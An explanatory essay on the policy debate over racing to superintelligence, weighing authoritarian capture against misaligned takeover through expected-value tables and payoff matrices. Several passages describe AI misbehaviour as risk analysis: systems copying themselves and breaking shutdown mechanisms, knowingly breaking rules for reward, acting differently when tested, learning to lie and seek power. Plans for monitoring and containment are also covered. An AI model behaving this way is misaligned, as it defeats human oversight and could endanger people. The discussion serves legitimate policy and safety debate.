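# Authoritarian Capture and Misalignment in the Argument over Racing to Superintelligence

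## Two feared outcomes and one shared forecast

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Companies in both the United States and China have made it their goal, and many researchers, executives and officials expect one of them to succeed within years. People who share this forecast disagree sharply about policy. Some favour racing, in which the United States develops AI as fast as it can to reach superintelligence before China, while others want everyone to slow down or stop. Both camps fear an irreversible catastrophe. Those who favour racing chiefly fear that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) will use a superintelligence to dominate the world permanently, while those who favour slowing down chiefly fear a superintelligence that no human controls.

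### The forecast

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines a superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire research field, on virtually any problem. It would do so even if the experts had ten years and the technology of 2010 to solve that single problem, and it would need a tenth of the time or less. AlphaGo does not qualify because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. A superintelligence would not be omnipotent, since the laws of physics and the limits of computation would still constrain it.

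The case for expecting such a system soon rests largely on three growth rates. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, investment in AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten, so a decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Ability may not grow in step with effective compute, however, and they allow that progress may hit a limit by the end of this decade. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts produced a slower forecast, giving AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that estimates have shortened quickly and that many people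 now expect human-level AI within a decade.

People on both sides of the policy dispute expect superintelligence soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, a leading argument for racing, assumes a short timeline. So does the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and cites leading experts who put it less than ten years away. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) classifies published expert statements and finds similar agreement. People who think the first builder of superintelligence will overpower everyone else and people who think humanity will lose control of it largely agree about the pace and extent of progress. They disagree about whether anyone can find a way to control it in time. A third group expects AI to replace much human labour without overturning the military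 balance or ending civilisation. This group rejects that shared forecast, so it is mostly outside this argument.

### A superintelligence that nobody controls

An AI system is misaligned if it has goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives two examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In the first, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The second is a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

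Some misalignment is too minor to worry about, such as a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which Thorstad points out would be misaligned. The slowing side fears misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals permanently take control from humans, whether or not humans survive. That requires a system that sees little wrong with disempowering humanity, or that wants something else so much that the wrong hardly matters to it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe how this might happen. An AI whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world that it fully controls. As its abilities outgrow those of its overseers, they become unable to recognise bad behaviour. By the time they find out, the AI may have copied itself many times and broken the systems meant to shut it down.

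A misaligned AI could harm people without malice. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a person who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam. Losing control of AI also need not mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency planning, uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the paper, even the cases where control cannot be regained range in severity from humans being marginalised to humans dying.

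Thorstad doubts that misalignment will ever reach that scale. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours. It refused and gave the correct moral reasons. This shows that Russell's scenario is too crude for a system that understands ordinary morality, but it shows much less about what a system will do when it acts on its own. Rendall and colleagues cite newer, less comforting evidence on that question, including AI systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward and frontier models that can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour. None of this is close to a takeover, but it means that good answers in a chat window are not enough to rule out misalignment on that scale.

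### A superintelligence that the Party controls

Authoritarian capture is the outcome in which an authoritarian government, here chiefly the CCP, gains lasting dominance through a superintelligence that obeys it. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic police and soldiers who never refuse an order, and AI systems that check every citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection. The fear is of lock-in, a situation that is practically impossible to reverse. Dictatorships have so far always been vulnerable to defecting soldiers, mass protests or foreign invasion. An obedient robot army would protect a ruler from the first two threats, and also from the third if it were the strongest army in the world.

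Authoritarian capture can only happen if somebody solves the alignment problem at least well enough for a superintelligence to obey the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). If the CCP builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, the result is a misaligned takeover rather than capture. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, observes that a misaligned American superintelligence could disempower both the United States and China. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, treat this as a dilemma because a misaligned system may take over, while a fully aligned one gives unparalleled power to whichever humans it serves.

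*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that the two risks may be anti-correlated, so that a lower risk of AI takeover would mean a higher risk of misuse. Someone who becomes more confident that engineers can control a superintelligence has, other things equal, more reason to care who the engineers work for.

### The assumption of a decisive strategic advantage

Global capture is possible only if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons about 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. A superintelligence could in principle produce such a gap within a few years. According to IAPS, once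 a group automates AI research, it uses its AI to build better AI, and a small initial lead grows into an economic, industrial and finally military lead.

Unlike Iraq, however, China has nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains that a decisive advantage requires bringing the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, which depends on a set of demanding technical conditions. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe nuclear deterrence as a key check on what even very advanced states can impose on others. According to the interview's summary, a first strike that was 95% effective would not change the stakes. Against an arsenal of 600 warheads, it would leave 30, enough to destroy 30 cities. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House's *The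 Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), also contends that advanced AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Aschenbrenner thinks it will, through sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and thousands of interceptors.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether anyone would get far enough ahead to try. If AI advances through numbered levels of capability, level 30 may well dominate level 15 without dominating level 29. Rivals also have ways to stay close. They can sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its models, and no major AI company can currently stop a determined state from stealing them. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that algorithms which help to design better algorithms could open a large gap quickly. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that a very fast takeoff might leave states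 exposed before they can adapt. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger if progress is gradual and the leaders stay close together than if progress is explosive, and nobody yet knows which it will be.

If the winner gains no decisive advantage, losing the race is much less frightening, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark, because the other nations can jointly resist the winner and may catch up in time. Lock-in inside China would still be possible, since robot police could control the population without any advantage over foreign armies. That would be a disaster for well over a billion people, but it would not end freedom everywhere. A misaligned AI would also need a decisive advantage over humanity to take over. Nuclear deterrence gives less protection against such an AI than against a state, because a program with copies in many countries may have nothing comparable to a state's cities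 that a missile could usefully threaten.

### Four possible results

With the terms in place, the next few decades could turn out in four ways:

1. A superintelligence obeys democratic governments, or firms based in democracies.
2. A superintelligence obeys the CCP.
3. A superintelligence obeys nobody.
4. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet.

The list is coarse. Even a superintelligence under democratic control could be dangerous, because Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system subverts the government above them. A superintelligence that obeys nobody might conceivably behave well. Some writers hope that it would arrive at the values humans would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational, though Rendall and colleagues reply that it could recognise those values and still not act on them. The list also omits war, which Rendall and colleagues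 treat as a separate danger and which could break out on the way to any of the four results.

Having no superintelligence is also different in kind from the other outcomes, because it can end at any time. Its value depends on what people do with the delay. Researchers might learn to align later systems, or China might use the time to catch up.

A forecast of arrival within years implies only that this last state of affairs will probably be short. It doesn't show which of the others will follow, so it can't settle whether to race. That decision requires both a ranking of the outcomes and a view of how each policy changes their chances. Someone who thinks AI takeover is the worst outcome may still want America to race if she believes that a more careless developer would build superintelligence if America slowed down. Someone who fears the CCP most may favour slowing down if he thinks China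 would do the same.

### Probabilities and weights

The weight, or expected loss, a person assigns to an outcome is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be, so someone who thinks an outcome is less likely can still give it more weight. Suppose human extinction has a value of 0 and a future led by democracies has a value of 1. Ana gives authoritarian capture a probability of 20% but thinks life under it would keep nine tenths of the value of the democratic future, so her expected loss is 0.20 × 0.1, or 0.02. Ben gives capture a probability of only 5% but considers it as bad as extinction, so his expected loss is 0.05 × 1, or 0.05, which is two and a half times Ana's.

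Someone can therefore think the danger from AI is high and still support racing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials would accept the probability of takeover but rank capture as equally bad or worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lean the other way, suggesting that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance.

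There is a further trap in the probabilities themselves. When someone says that the chance of misaligned takeover is 26%, the figure is normally unconditional: it averages over whatever policies governments may adopt. If racing and slowing are the only options, then

P(takeover) = P(takeover | racing) × P(racing) + P(takeover | slowing) × P(slowing)

where the upright bar means "given". Let Ana think that takeover has a 30% chance under racing and 10% under slowing, and that the world will race with a probability of 80%. Her overall figure is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20, which is 26%. Ben also says 26%, but he thinks that the chance is 26% whatever anyone does. On Ana's view slowing would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and on Ben's it would cut nothing. A survey that asked each of them for one number would record perfect agreement.

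Published arguments often contain conditional probabilities of another kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case for concern about takeover, which Thorstad sets out, rests on six claims: that powerful agentic AI will become feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build it, that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive, that some of the misaligned ones will seek power, that this will scale to the disempowerment of all humanity, and that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it, so a reader can multiply their probabilities. Six steps at 80% each would again give about 26%. But the conditions are earlier steps in the argument, and the product is a single overall figure. To compare policies, a reader would have to estimate all six steps twice, once assuming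 racing and once assuming slowing.

Even "given slowing" is too vague. The United States could slow down alone, or the United States and China could both slow down under an agreement that each can verify. Ana might keep her 10% estimate for the agreement but raise it to 25% for the United States slowing alone, if she expects Chinese developers to continue at full speed.

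## The case for racing

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues against slowing down. If the United States slowed alone, he expects that China would overtake it, and if the two countries agreed to slow together, he expects that one of them would cheat. Before publishing it, he had spent a year at OpenAI researching how to control AI systems smarter than people. He now manages an investment fund, and *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told its investors in November 2026 to expect superintelligence in 2028.

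His argument has four main premises:

1. The first country with a superintelligence can overpower all others, even those with nuclear weapons.
2. China has a realistic chance of being that country.
3. A dictator who controls a superintelligence need never lose power.
4. A treaty to slow down would collapse.

He concludes that the United States and its allies must keep a comfortable lead. That conclusion also depends on people learning to control a superintelligence before the lead runs out, and he is much less sure of this.

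### Military power and Chinese competition

Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to an army going from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a couple of years after that. Robots would also build more robot factories, so the leader would have far more weapons as well as better ones. On this view, a lead of one to three years would decide any war. If AI improves itself quickly enough, a few months might be enough, because superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's forces before anyone had built the new weapons.

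The education writer Stefan Bauschard doubts that a better model leads so directly to military dominance. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why the argument leaves out manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. Aschenbrenner can reply that a superintelligence with robot workers would supply most of these. But factories and power stations take time to build, so the reply is weaker for a lead of a few months than for one of several years.

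Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could still compete despite American export controls on chips, which many people thought had put it out of the race. He estimated that Huawei's best AI chip gave between a third and a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip, and that a determined state could afford the extra expense. He thought electricity would be the tighter limit, since the largest training cluster might need 100 gigawatts. China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

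He thought America's main advantage was better algorithms, which might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought China could easily steal them, because someone could explain the key ideas in an hour-long call. China might even steal a finished automated AI researcher, let it improve itself with fewer precautions, and reach superintelligence first.

The danger of theft is a much better reason to protect the labs than to speed them up. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) uses this danger to argue against racing. In July 2026 a security startup broke into OpenAI through two employee accounts, and a hostile state could presumably do better. If China can copy whatever American labs build, faster American progress also speeds up China, and the United States has no lead that would give it time for safety work. Harjas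 concludes that the labs should not push the frontier until they are secure. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is urgent and wants the government to lock the labs down, but he would keep racing in the meantime.

### A dictatorship without end

Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. Democracy lets people discover their mistakes and change course, and a regime that nobody could remove would end that process, perhaps for billions of years. His objection to permanent dictatorship therefore doesn't assume that American values are correct.

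He admits that he doesn't know what the CCP intends and that it might leave other countries alone. He distrusts it because of its record, including the detention of about a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and its threats against Taiwan. He does not estimate how much of the future's value would survive under such a regime.

The point about correcting mistakes applies to any government with an obedient robot army, including an American one. Aschenbrenner himself writes that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power, and he hopes that the American constitution would restrain whoever held it. His preference for an American victory therefore depends on constitutional restraints surviving a technology that he expects to remove every historical threat to a dictator's rule. It is reasonable to think these restraints are more likely to survive than anything that restrains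 the CCP, but he gives little argument that their chances are good.

### Why a treaty might not hold

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments will not accept painful limits on AI until they believe superintelligence is close and dangerous. By then, they will also believe that whoever builds it first will dominate the rest. Each side then has a strong motive to cheat, and to do so first in case the other is already cheating. He calls this kind of cheating "breakout", meaning a secret crash programme that wins the race before anyone can respond.

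Aschenbrenner compares two kinds of nuclear disarmament. The arms control of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so either side would have gained little by secretly building more. If both had gone down to zero, the first to rebuild a small arsenal could have threatened the other with destruction. He thinks a halt to AI development would be like going down to zero, because a few months of secret work could be decisive. He adds that disarmament is especially fragile while technology is changing fast, and cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War.

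This is a serious argument, but it depends heavily on the first premise. A country has much less reason to break a treaty for a somewhat better economy and army than for control of the world. Anyone who thinks nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence should therefore be more hopeful about a treaty.

The argument also requires that the cheat stay hidden for long enough. That would be difficult with the 100-gigawatt cluster Aschenbrenner himself forecasts, since no country could easily conceal so many power stations. A treaty signed late would be harder to police, because by then a cheat might need only existing data centres and an AI that can already do the research. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recommends that the United States prepare early by building technology to verify possible agreements, while keeping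 its other options open.

Recent diplomacy gives Aschenbrenner some support. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up, and for democracies to coordinate and to negotiate with authoritarian powers. Stan (2026) describes the hostile Chinese response in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. But Amodei's essay also urged Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China, so Beijing's anger doesn't show how it would respond to an offer without that demand.

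The mood had improved a little by November, when President Trump met Xi Jinping and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Days earlier *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, had warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the journal did not call for slowing down. The only specific commitment American officials described was to keep humans involved in military decisions, which wouldn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Aschenbrenner's prediction about a treaty that does limit development is still untested.

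He favours a deal with China once the United States has clearly won. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and the spread of dangerous technology. This would leave the Party in charge at home, perhaps permanently, so the race is mainly meant to prevent it from ruling everyone else.

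China would also have to trust a promise from a country that could overpower it at any time. Aschenbrenner himself warns that a state falling behind has a strong incentive to attack its rival's data centres before the gap becomes permanent. The danger in the months before it is signed could therefore outweigh the deal's benefits.

### Control as an unsolved problem

Aschenbrenner takes misalignment seriously. *IIIc. Superalignment*, the series' chapter on controlling AI, describes controlling systems much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable technical problem. The main method at the time was to have people rate an AI's answers and then train it to give more answers like the ones they preferred. This stops working once people can no longer judge the answers. If an AI wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, no human rater could tell whether the code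 contained a hidden security flaw. Aschenbrenner also worries about systems that learn by trial and error over long periods. An AI trained to make money might learn to lie and seek power because those strategies work.

His plan has two stages. In the first, people would align systems somewhat smarter than themselves. AI assistants would help them find errors, and researchers would study whether honesty learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones. Researchers might also build lie detectors that read an AI's internal activity. In the second, millions of these trusted systems would work out how to align their far more capable successors. Isolated computers and constant monitoring would limit the damage if something went wrong, though he doubts that they could contain a true superintelligence.

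His greatest fear is that AI might go from roughly human ability to vastly superhuman ability in less than a year, so that methods that had worked months earlier would fail. The lead matters for safety because it would allow the United States to pause at such a moment. He suggests a delay of perhaps six months, or moving a large share of computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. A country two years ahead could do this and stay in front, but he thinks a country only two months ahead would almost certainly press on.

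The chapter and its 17 footnotes give no probability of misaligned takeover. The closest estimate is "a pretty reasonable shot" that the plan for somewhat superhuman systems will mostly work, which covers only the first stage. If that phrase means 70%, and the second stage also has a 70% chance given success in the first, the whole plan would succeed about half the time. If both chances are 90%, it would succeed about four times in five. The phrase fits either figure, and a reader who accepts the rest of the chapter could support or oppose racing depending on which one is meant.

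He does give a partial ranking. He writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk", and adds in a footnote that he worries most about general chaos, including new weapons of mass destruction, wars and dangers that nobody has thought of. He then warns against underrating authoritarianism. He therefore puts general chaos ahead of both authoritarian capture and misaligned takeover, and he wants a lead partly for the time and power to keep the peace. The ranking still leaves out how far apart these dangers are and how much extra risk of takeover he would accept to keep China from winning.

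### If the lead is too short

Suppose that the leading country needs some extra time to make its superintelligence controllable, and that its rival keeps going while it waits. The result then depends on whether the lead is longer than the wait:

| Extra time that control requires | Two-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | The leader builds a superintelligence it controls | The leader builds a superintelligence it controls |
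| Six months | The leader must risk losing control or fall behind | The leader waits and is still 18 months ahead |
| Five years | The leader must risk losing control or fall behind | The leader must risk losing control or fall behind |

The six-month delay is Aschenbrenner's example, and the five-year delay is only an illustration. If control takes no extra time, any lead is enough, and the race determines who owns the superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest when control takes months, because a long lead then prevents both authoritarian capture and misalignment.

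If learning to control superintelligence takes five years, Aschenbrenner's argument fails even if all four of his premises are true. The United States could press on after two years and probably lose control of what it built, or it could keep waiting and let China overtake it. But unless Chinese researchers solved the problem sooner, their superintelligence would not obey the Party either. Racing would then decide only which country's AI escaped. The only policy that would help is a long halt by every country, which he thinks no treaty can deliver. Even if he is right about treaties, that would no longer be a reason to race.

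Even a long enough lead helps only if somebody uses it to work on safety, and many people doubt that the extra time would achieve much. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no lab had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety, and that people were counting "way too much on luck". A government that has won a race by treating every month as vital may find it hard to give up six months of its lead because engineers are worried, especially if the evidence is ambiguous and the government isn't sure how far behind China is.

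The fear of permanent dictatorship explains why losing would be terrible, but it does not show that racing is the safest response. Racing is safest only if China is close enough to overtake a slower America, treaties would fail, and superintelligence can be brought under control before America's lead runs out. In his own writing, Aschenbrenner is most anxious about the last condition.

### Advocates who see little danger of takeover

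Other people want to race because they think a misaligned takeover is very unlikely. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" argues that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone, because it isn't alive. He thinks it is no more likely to turn on its owner than a toaster is. In his view, the greatest risk of AI is that China "wins global AI dominance" and the West does not (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He believes that China sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and means to spread that model across the world. He wants the West to pursue AI with "maximum force and speed".

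These two beliefs are compatible, since a missile has no goals either and still gives its owner power. But being alive has little to do with the danger. The key-collecting agent wasn't alive, and it still pursued the wrong thing. An AI that plans and acts for months at a time could cause harm in the same way, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. Andreessen's argument addresses the fear that AI will hate people, but not Aschenbrenner's worry about training.

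Trump took a similar line in September 2026, after several heads of rival AI companies had backed Amodei's call to slow down. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and calling the companies' fears a hoax. He also said robots were not going to take over the world. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that he presented the slowdown campaign as such a conspiracy. Two months later he seemed less certain, saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also considers the risks overblown. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice to the industry: "Run as fast as you can." Nvidia sells the industry's chips, so he has a commercial reason to say this, though that doesn't make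 him wrong.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, criticizes the slowdown without relying on a forecast about takeover. Leavy argues that Amodei's plan threatens both ways to win the race, which are reaching superintelligence first and publishing the model that everyone else downloads, modifies and builds on. China already leads in the second, and people downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. Winning this way would give China influence, particularly over developing countries. That influence would fall far short of authoritarian capture, in which citizens could not escape an obedient robot army, because companies that have built their products on Qwen can switch to another model.

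David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors, but also said that a company with frightening unreleased models was right to slow down voluntarily. His objection is about who should decide to slow down, and someone could accept it whether or not they think misalignment is likely.

Andreessen and Aschenbrenner support racing for different reasons, so they would respond differently to new evidence. If AI takeover has almost no chance of happening, it carries almost no weight however terrible it would be, and even a mild dislike of Chinese dominance is enough to justify racing. Andreessen's support for racing is therefore weak evidence of how bad he thinks capture would be compared with extinction. To change his mind about speed, a critic would first have to convince him that AI can pursue goals nobody gave it.

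Aschenbrenner already expects current methods for controlling AI to fail on superhuman systems, and he thinks a careful leader with enough time can probably find better ones. Proof that AI can deceive its developers would not surprise him, and he would want the leader to respond by slowing down at the critical moment. Andreessen sees no need to use a lead for safety, so his case for racing does not include such a pause. Evidence against Aschenbrenner's position would instead include signs that control will take many years or that the leader will refuse to stop.

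## The case for slowing or stopping

People who want to slow or stop AI development often conflate two arguments. One is that nobody can control a superintelligence, so it does not matter who builds it. The other is that racing makes several disasters more likely, while the winner may never get the benefits it raced for. Both favour slowing down, but they need very different evidence. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of AI takeover has to reject the first argument, but can still think that racing is a mistake.

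### It does not matter who builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody can control a superintelligence. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades. If a superintelligence kills everyone whoever builds it, a Chinese one is no worse than an American one, and there is no authoritarian capture to fear. Progress in either country is still alarming. In *Will AI Kill Us All* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), an interview about the book, Soares wants the two countries and others to work together to stop superintelligence from being built.

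The same belief would remove most of the temptation to cheat on a treaty. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an answer on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that building a superintelligence would "straightforwardly be global suicide". A government that understood this would gain nothing by building one in secret. If a leader did not understand this, an alliance of world powers could step in and change that leader's incentives.

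Yudkowsky and Soares's argument removes the motive to cheat only if AI takeover is nearly certain and leaders in Washington and Beijing believe that it is. A president who thinks the chance of takeover is 20% and the prize is control of the world still has a motive to cheat, even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. MIRI has compiled Chinese statements that show a willingness to talk about governing AI, but a government can want talks without believing that building superintelligence would be suicidal.

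Yudkowsky and Soares also reject a joint project by all countries. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, another answer on the site, compares it to an international collaboration of alchemists, who could no more turn lead into gold together than alone. Physicists have since done it, in minute amounts, using particle accelerators and a theory of the atomic nucleus, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's call for a long global ban. If Anyone Builds It says only that the question of whose values a controlled superintelligence should serve is thorny, and that development must halt whatever the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need to decide how bad rule by the CCP would be, because they think a superintelligence is very unlikely to obey the Party.

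### The same argument at lower odds

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a future under the CCP is worth half as much as one led by democracies, that takeover means extinction, and that the risk of takeover is the same whoever builds the superintelligence. On the scale where extinction is 0 and the democratic future is 1, the expected values are:

| Chance of takeover | America builds it | China builds it | Difference the builder makes | Loss from takeover if America builds it |
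|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.95 |

If the risk of takeover is 95%, it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence, but the claim that it does not matter is false at 50% or 20%. At 50%, the choice of builder matters half as much as it would with no risk of takeover, and at 20% it matters four fifths as much. In the 20% row, the choice of builder also makes twice as much difference as the risk of takeover.

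If an American superintelligence would have a 50% chance of causing extinction, there is still a good argument for delay. Even if America were certain to win the race, a delay that reduced this risk could be worth a great deal. But the argument depends on what researchers achieve during the delay. If the chance of extinction is 20%, making America's superintelligence safer can lower that risk by at most 20 percentage points, and supporters of racing can fairly ask how much of that reduction a delay would deliver and how likely China is to win in the meantime.

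Who builds superintelligence matters even more if one developer is more careless. If the risk of takeover is 40% for America and 60% for China, the difference in expected value between them is 0.40, up from 0.25 when both face a 50% risk. This is why Aschenbrenner worries about a Chinese lab stealing an automated researcher and taking fewer precautions with it.

MIRI puts the danger more cautiously than the book's title does, saying that if anyone builds a superhuman AI "using present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Catastrophe could be the most likely outcome at 60%, and the methods might change. Aschenbrenner also expects present methods to fail, but he thinks researchers can probably find better ones in time. Yudkowsky and Soares do not, and showing that today's training methods are inadequate doesn't settle their disagreement with him.

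Anyone between those views also has to take seriously a point that Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* grants to supporters of racing: the more important you expect AI to be, the more important it is that the free world gets it first. The essay then argues that safety measures would affect the race too little to matter.

### Several risks at once

The case against racing does not depend on AI takeover being nearly certain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or cause comparable harm. A misaligned AI could take over, or somebody could use an obedient one to dominate the world. A country could start a war to stop its rival from reaching superintelligence first. A series of smaller shocks could end in collapse. Or people could gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do as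 they are told, until human decisions no longer matter.

Solving alignment removes only the danger of misaligned takeover. If the five dangers were independent and each had a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. That figure shows how moderate risks add up, but some of the danger would remain under any policy, so only the risk that racing adds counts against it. The five dangers include somebody using an obedient AI to dominate the world. Authoritarian capture is a case of this, and supporters of racing expect it to be less likely if America moves fast.

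Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises the risks mainly because it leaves less time. They use a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as people know how to handle the most capable system. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a developer is about to pass that point, but these are of little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of AI, and to use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long.

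Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider the objection that researchers may need powerful systems to learn how to align powerful systems, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. They respond that much of the necessary work is political, and a faster model doesn't produce a treaty or a well-considered law any sooner. A country with a long lead could make up for lost months of technical work by assigning far more automated researchers to safety. But they expect competition to shift those researchers to making AI more capable, which seems likely in a close race and less certain in a lopsided one.

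### The doubtful prize

A government that wins the race might also not gain a decisive strategic advantage, because that advantage belongs to whoever controls the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think people are most likely to lose control during a sudden explosion in capability, which is also what could open a decisive lead. The larger the lead such an explosion could produce, the less certain anyone can be that a government would control the AI.

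Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, thinks that even a controlled superintelligence might not enable a country to impose its will on others. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose the governments it wanted. The few inhabitants of North Sentinel Island have driven off everyone who tried to establish contact, using stone-age weapons, though Mateusz admits that outsiders have little to gain there. These cases concern imposing one's will by morally acceptable means, and a regime with fewer scruples would need a smaller advantage. They are therefore better evidence that America could not remake China than that China could not dominate everyone else.

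*'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay addressed to supporters of racing, asks what America would do with a lead of a year or two. If America stands by while China catches up, it has gained little. Aschenbrenner proposes using the lead to negotiate a settlement, but the offer is persuasive only if China believes America might use its advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the effect of all this through four payoff tables. The numbers show how good each result is for one state, and they ask readers to trust only the order:

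| What the payoffs reflect | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top two rows, a state does better by racing, whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant strategy in the third row, but there a state that races still does equally well if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Holding back is the better choice only in the bottom row, where they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. So their conclusion depends heavily on cooperation working, because the dangers of a race and the doubts about its prize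 are not enough by themselves to support it.

In every row, a state does better by racing if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether it should race in that case. They think no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to. The tables also leave out their suggestion that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If a race between the two might well kill everyone and life under the rival would be bearable, then "only the rival races" should score higher than "both race", and the state would do best to hold back even if its rival raced.

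### The Manhattan Trap

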